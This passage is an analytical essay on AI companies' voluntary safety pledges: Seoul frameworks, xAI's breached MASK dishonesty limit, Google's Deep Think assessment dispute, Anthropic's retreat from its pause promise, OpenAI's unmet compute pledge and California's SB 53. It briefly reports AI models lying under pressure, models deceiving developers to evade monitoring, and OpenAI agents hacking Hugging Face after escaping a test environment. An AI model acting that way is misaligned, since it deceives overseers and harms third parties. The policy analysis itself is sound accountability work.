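Pledges have a weaker record as preparation for federal law. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments, it said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation, and the companies expected regulation to eventually replace their promises. Three years later, Congress had not passed such a law, and Trump opposes one. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, but the people at the September meeting disagreed about what should follow it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean Sacks considered the job done. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end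 to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The signatories left room for future "laws or regulations" in a passage Basu calls vague.

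## The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks

The White House promises of 2023 left outsiders to work out what would count as keeping them. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by a set date, which anyone could check by visiting a website. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed at first, and the total is now 20. The update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the pledge to 21 May 2024 and shows that others had joined by 7 February 2025.

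Each company pledged to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing its frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) for severe risks and acting on the results. According to the UK government's announcement, a framework would set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company would also explain how it planned to stay below its thresholds, and it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. The thresholds were due before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, also lists promises to give internal oversight enough resources and to be open about how the company was carrying out the pledge.

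Companies could set their thresholds where they liked, although they agreed to take advice from governments and others. The UK government announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds. They aimed to have proposals ready by the French summit too. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a standard that the companies had not written themselves.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

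The latest full version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is undated, lists safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM and Samsung published other kinds of documents. IBM summarised how it already governed AI, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung wrote a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counted nothing from the other six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral later came last on safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

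The number of frameworks rose quickly around the deadline and then stopped rising. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve, and so did the December 2025 edition, the latest dated count. Companies that already had a framework kept revising it, but those that had missed the deadline faced no new deadline for publishing one.

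Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the pledge. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted many of the others, though some of those companies may have been planning a framework anyway.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline only in form. On 10 February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". The draft therefore covered none of the models that people were using. xAI promised an updated version within three months and took more than six. Later that month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks companies' safety promises, praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, and called on every signatory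 to follow through.

Companies were also slow to publish their test results. The pledge to be open covered these results but set no deadline for publishing them. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In July xAI released Grok 4 with no public safety report, and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. xAI published its first model card in August, along with the finished framework.

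### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish its framework on time and still omit content it had promised to include. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
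| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
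| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |

All twelve companies included oversight and updates, which a company can describe in general terms. The Seoul pledge also called for thresholds and a promise not to develop or deploy a model that could not be kept below them. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. By that stricter count, six of the twenty signatories had delivered what they promised, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause two months later.

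METR's comparison shows whether a framework contains an element such as a threshold, but a framework can contain a threshold and still leave most of the decision open. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, for instance, if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results showed meaningful help. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lets the company take account of what other developers have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable as an estimate of added harm, but it means one careless developer can lower the standard for the rest.

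Nobody has yet shown that the frameworks reduce risk. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that their effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited. In implementation terms, the frameworks are outputs, and an investigator who wanted to learn about outcomes would have to look at what a company does when a test result gets in the way of a launch. xAI and Google have each provided a case.

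### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 included a numerical one. xAI would release a system only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was "less than 1 out of 2". The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A tester might ask whether a product has a known fault, then tell the model to act as the manufacturer's press officer and ask again. xAI calculated the rate as the share of questions on which the model held a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicted it.

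Six days after the date on the framework, xAI published a model card for a new coding model. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, but the framework allowed only rates below 50 per cent.

xAI's answer was that the result raised no "serious concerns", because it had built the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the score. The training had taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear intent to do something forbidden, which would include a request to lie. xAI also pointed out that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks useful for making weapons or hacking, and judged the overall risk to be low.

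Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, takes this to mean that xAI thought the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI acted as if it did not, but never mentioned the limit in the card, and the framework does not exempt coding models. xAI also wrote in the card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running nearly all the tests it had run on Grok 4.

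The framework did offer xAI a possible defence, because its last section says the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that xAI gives to trusted defenders. xAI could have argued that a coding tool also deserved an exception, but it would have had to say what the benefits were and why they outweighed a failed test. Unlike in the example, xAI had also made the model available to ordinary users through partner companies. By the framework's wording, xAI broke its own condition for release, and it has not shown that it considered an exception.

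It is less clear whether the breach made anyone less safe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay, complains that xAI never directly acknowledged the breach, but also calls the limit itself absurdly lax. It argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model turning against its developers on a catastrophic scale. Gallagher, by contrast, objects to the coding exemption. A coding model often works as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision, so a tendency to deceive may matter more there than in conversation.

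Later models were close to the limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, according to Gallagher. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives another xAI model a rate of 47 per cent when it reasons before answering and 63 per cent when it does not. That model passed only with reasoning on, and the framework did not state which setting counted.

xAI kept the limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote that December to comply with a new California law. By the following summer it had removed the number. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, the company weighs test results with other evidence and reaches "an overall judgment". This could be learning, since critics had called MASK a poor measure of the risk. But xAI did not replace it with a better number, and under the new wording an outsider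 holding a model card could not show that a release broke the rules.

### Google's stronger Deep Think

Google's case depends on what counts as a "material increase in performance". Under the framework in force in February 2026, Google assesses the severe risks of each new frontier model before its first release. It repeats the assessment for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or have improved materially. Google itself runs the tests that measure the improvement and decides whether it is material.

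On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons at greater length. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. On problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the scores were 81.5 and 14.3 per cent. Google published no new risk assessment with the update. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes Nathan Calvin, who asked whether there was a safety document and thought it "nuts" if Google had not written one after such a jump.

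When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. That evaluation was Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the previous November. When asked a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz reports that Google corrected its first statement and finally said that the framework did not technically require a new assessment.

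A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the new model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think, as SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Deep Think ran on the older model. The most charitable reading is that the spokesperson was being imprecise, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is itself based on Gemini 3 Pro.

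The case that a new assessment was due is strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent on the same puzzles, which suggests that most of Deep Think's gain over Gemini 3 Pro came from the new model. Longer reasoning might explain some of the gain, because Google had compared Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode. Google had also set a precedent in 2025, when it gave an earlier Deep Think its own document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. According to The Decoder, Google carried out a full framework review then because of "exceptional differences" from previous models.

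Google's approach allows it to skip some assessments. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had stayed below the threshold in every area except hacking. Reaching the threshold there was a warning that a later model might reach the critical level before anyone tested again. Gemini 3 Pro's evaluation was therefore a weak basis for releasing a stronger model, at least in that area.

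Google may nevertheless have tested the model in time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the framework, focused on Deep Think mode. The model had become better at hacking but did not reach the critical level in that or any other area. Its average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 represents human performance. Google did not state when it ran these tests. If it finished them before 12 February, it assessed the model in time and published a week late; otherwise, users had the stronger model for some days before Google completed its assessment.

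Publishing late would not have broken the framework, because Google did not promise there to publish assessments. It said only that it would aim to tell governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to the public. Critics can fault Google for a lack of openness under the Seoul pledge, but they cannot show from public documents that it broke its own testing rule. Google revised the framework in April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version better overall but found that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

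### Why the deadline worked better than the thresholds

A missing framework is easy to notice. Once the deadline had passed, METR and the Midas Project could list the companies that had published nothing, and journalists could repeat the list without any expertise. A framework is also easy to produce, because it delays no product and the company can leave out whatever it expects to be inconvenient. The only pressure to keep the pledge was reputational, and such pressure works best when the public can see a breach and the company can fix it by publishing a document.

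Companies have to apply a threshold at a difficult time, when a model is finished and rivals are releasing theirs. The people who apply it work for the company that wants to launch, and that company holds most of the evidence. Vague wording makes it easier for them to decide that the rule doesn't apply, as "material" did for Google. But xAI's limit was very clear, and xAI released the model anyway. A precise rule makes a breach visible afterwards, but preventing one requires someone involved in the launch decision to have the authority to block the release.

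The evidence for this difference is uneven. Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, but there is no similar figure for thresholds, because nobody outside the companies knows how many release decisions they made or how many models they held back. The known disputes arose where a company had disclosed enough for somebody to object. No one could have compared xAI's 71.9 per cent with the limit if the company had not published it. Calvin complained about this incentive during the Deep Think dispute, saying that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny, while those that do nothing may escape it.

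The Seoul pledge named no body to rule on such disputes, so they end without a decision. xAI never had to explain why a coding model was exempt, and it could later delete the number. Nobody decided what counts as a material increase in performance either, so Google can decide again at its next release. A court or regulator would gradually settle the meaning by applying the phrase to successive cases. The lack of a ruling also hurts companies that have behaved well, because if Google did finish its tests before releasing Deep Think, it has nobody independent to confirm that.

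Gallagher compares this with financial accounting in the United States, where the standards are written by a specialist nonprofit under a federal regulator's oversight, not by the companies being audited. The analogy is limited because accountants have had far longer to agree on how to measure profit than AI researchers have had to agree on how to measure a model's help in building a weapon. Gallagher accepts that legislators are probably the wrong people to write technical standards for AI, and warns that an auditor can do little with a framework that requires little. But an auditor could resolve some disputes without new science, and could have settled the main factual question about Deep Think just by checking the dates of Google's tests.

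## Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, and OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026. OpenAI never delivered the computing power, according to people familiar with the work of the team that expected it. A long delegation chain like Oakland's cannot explain these results, because each company could have kept its promise without anyone else's agreement.

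### The pause rule of 2023

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic would need stronger protection against theft before training a level 3 model, and stronger protection against misuse before releasing it.

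Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. To leave time to stop, it would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. The warning threshold would be set a factor of six below the dangerous level. For example, if the threshold is 10 units and the danger begins at 60, a model that passes at just under 10 is tested again at just under 40, so the company can detect the risk before the model reaches 60.

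Anthropic also said that a catastrophic risk from another developer's model would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which responded to a British government proposal, says the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and describes the pause as perhaps its most notable feature.

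### How the wording changed

| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause the training of equally or more capable models until security is adequate | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
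| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards and publish the risks, with no general duty to pause | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |

The broader exception for rivals appeared in the second version, in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the company wrote that it believed those safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. In the 2025 text, the exception is in a footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own model would add little to the risk.

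The pause had therefore been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it, though many people had not noticed the condition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

Anthropic also made smaller changes, for reasons of varying quality. After the first year it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It based one change on experience, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of quality.

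Anthropic's changes in spring 2025 look more questionable. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, though it also described some capabilities that would require more than level 3 protection. In mid-May it narrowed the list of insiders whom level 3 security had to stop, and it activated level 3 safeguards the same month. The company argued that these insiders had little bearing on the relevant dangers, which may be right, but it relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

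Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), completely rewritten for version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its level 3 safeguards, but it moved stronger protections, including security against theft by states, to its recommendations for the industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also drops the promise to save for a pause. In April 2026 the company added a clarification that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, as any company can.

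In exchange, Anthropic took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must also keep a public list of safety goals and report whether it met them. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparison with rivals' models, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the Risk Report.

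### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

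These clauses do not cover the situation a race is most likely to produce. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all within months of a highly capable model, and one of the three is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals are not all safe, so it has no duty to delay. The rules about evidence also make a delay less likely, because they require clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

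The arithmetic of the seventy clearances also applies to these clauses. A company could keep the 2023 promise on its own, but the clause about careful rivals takes effect only if all of them qualify. If each of three rivals has an 80 per cent chance of qualifying, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 51 per cent. Conditional promises can still work if several companies adopt them and can check on one another, because none then falls behind by being careful. But no company will act if each waits for proof that the others have acted first.

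A third clause, which is easier to trigger, applies if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome the clause and hope other companies will copy it.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had worked in some respects. The company built better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet the level 3 standard, and it put the whole standard into effect at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it describes a real case in which a written rule led to a safeguard. Anthropic also credits its example for the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months.

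Other parts had gone badly. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed one. But its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, though passing did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards also looked too difficult for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, describes security against top-priority attacks by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

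Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led work on version 3.0, gave another reason for the change: the earlier policy, Gallagher quotes him as saying, put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic assessed its own models, and finding one dangerous could stop its work. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, his account suggests that a pause rule can do harm while it is in force by giving the people who assess a model a reason to underestimate its capabilities.

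Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping would not have helped anyone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

On this argument, a pause is only lost time. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have been a credible signal, because a company that gives up revenue over a danger is plainly not exaggerating it for publicity. They doubt that a report admitting high risk would get the same attention if the company released the model anyway. But they accept that the competitive problem is real, and they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but came to prefer an honest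 statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept.

In July 2024, Gallagher reports, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns, so even a well-meaning company would have to behave like one that maximised profit. They were right about the pause, but their explanation is harder to confirm. Falling behind would reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its influence over safety, and a company worried about either would have made the same decision.

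### Learning or retreat

Anthropic changed from fixed lists of safeguards to written arguments about risk partly because it had run its tests for more than two years and found that they gave unclear answers. It was learning from some results, which World Airways didn't have when it replaced its hiring plan in Oakland, even though a written argument is easier than a list to adjust to reach a desired conclusion.

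Anthropic had no such experience with the pause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went on, "has not yet arisen". It had already considered dangerous rivals in 2023 and decided that they were no excuse, citing the risk of a "race to the bottom". It had since learned that governments were not about to impose the same rules on everyone. That is a serious reason to change a plan that relied on later regulation, but the change was still a retreat from the original promise.

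The timing gives the critics some support. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop a case that it had dealt with certain risks. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. In the company's favour, it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although its policy did not yet require one.

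Internal records from before February 2026 would be the best evidence of Anthropic's motive for the revision. If staff expected the next model to need safeguards that the company could not supply, the revision was probably a way to escape the promise, but if that point was years away, it looks more like planning. Outsiders can watch whether Anthropic delays a model under the new rules when it has a clear lead, and whether it campaigns for binding regulation, since by its own reasoning a pause would be worthwhile only under common rules. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that its campaigning fell short of what that reasoning called for.

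By April, in the first months under version 3.0, Anthropic had met two of its published goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, a fairly easy output to deliver, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. That change tightened the policy, which is slight evidence that the company was not interested only in loosening its obligations.

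### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, some of them citing competitors. For the Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts accused the companies of changing their own standards and wrote that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

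Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. Anthropic came first despite having dropped its promise to pause, largely because of its transparency, research and governance. The reviewers still advised it to reverse that decision.

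The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers choose their own weightings, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a C+ is best read as the opinion of a panel worried about AI risk. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights and leave safety controls to their customers.

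Anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the old and new texts, so it depends less on the panel's outlook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy contains no such plan, but it sets out a procedure for going ahead when the risk from the whole industry's models is high.

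Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Index shows four companies moving in the same direction, but it does not show that one led the others. Google's 2025 framework, for instance, already let the company take rivals' releases into account.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, called this "not a small amount".

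The team lasted less than a year. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised share. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power blocked its more ambitious ideas.

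The pledge was worded too loosely to determine how much computing power was due in any year. A source told Kahn that the team never learned which of several readings the company intended. The table shows three of these readings for a company that had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
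| 5 per cent a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the reading of the pledge most generous to the team, OpenAI was far behind within months, but under the least generous it could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still had until July 2027 to make up the difference. OpenAI closed the team instead of giving it a schedule, which left the pledge with no obvious recipient. The company could have argued that safety work by other teams counted, since it had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute.

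OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment, so it did not make that argument to him. Leike had resigned in May 2024, days before the article, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasised testing the models then in development over theoretical work on future ones. In Kahn's account, they did not dispute the shortage or give a figure.

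Sutskever left in the same week as Leike. OpenAI then reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, and folded their work into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including another cofounder, John Schulman.

OpenAI's pledge amounted to an unfunded mandate inside a single firm, because the team had the duty but other executives decided who got the chips. A town may have too few housing inspectors because the state never sent the money. OpenAI, however, had promised a share of computing power that it had already secured, so it had the capacity and chose to use it for other things. Each request for extra chips needed approval from managers who also had products to supply.

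For a time, Sutskever seems to have been what Bardach called a fixer. Kahn's sources said he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage of computing power then grew worse. Another said it had troubled the team from the start, which suggests the pledge was in trouble even while Sutskever was there to defend it.

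The evidence against OpenAI comes mainly from anonymous sources, some of whom may have had grievances. But there are many of them for such a small team, and Leike's public statement supports their account. They also had a reason to keep quiet, because people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision, was embarrassed by it and would change it. OpenAI could have settled the main question by publishing how much computing power the team received.

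Anyone can date Anthropic's retreat to the day, because the company published each version of its policy with a list of changes. OpenAI's shortfall became public only because insiders disclosed it. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, a modest commitment that makes it easier to discover when the company breaks its other commitments.

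### Proposals for shared limits

Rules binding every developer would avoid the problem that Kaplan described. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved. Version 3.0 recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models, and whether each case is good enough. Until governments set up such a system, auditors or standards organisations might make these decisions by voluntary agreement.

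The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that would slow development when needed. David Krueger, one of the Index's reviewers, welcomed recent gestures by company leaders towards coordinating a pause or slowdown, but complained that the leaders were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

A shared limit would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone if every serious competitor joined. They would also have to agree on how to measure it, and someone would have to check their figures. Anthropic could not always tell whether its own models had crossed its own thresholds, and under a shared limit each developer would also need to know whether its rivals' unreleased models had crossed the limit.

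## California's law that makes companies follow their own safety policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Some company leaders had wanted a law that would bind all large developers in roughly this way. But each company writes its own framework, so two companies can both obey the law while taking very different amounts of care.

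SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature left out the earlier bill's annual audits, 72-hour incident reports and larger fines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to work out a new approach. Other states followed a similar course. The strictest state bills failed and the ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

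### What a company must do

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties apply to developers of such models that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of model weights and its use of outside assessors. The act sets no minimum for any of them. A company that seldom uses outside assessors, for example, could meet the requirement on that subject by saying so.

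When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.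 These categories leave out many incidents. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 in an attack that lasted two and a half days, but no injuries have been reported. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack therefore probably depends on whether escaping a test environment unnoticed counts as deceiving the developer.

The act also protects employees who work on these risks. A company may not punish them for taking concerns to the Attorney General or make them sign a contract that forbids it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

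### Who enforces the law

Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for fines under these rules. Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them. The act gives neither office any staff or money for this work. Under the same act, work on a public computing cluster cannot begin until lawmakers appropriate funds. Enforcement has no such condition, so the two offices have these duties even without funding. The Attorney General can at least draw on an existing department, and the state's November complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta.

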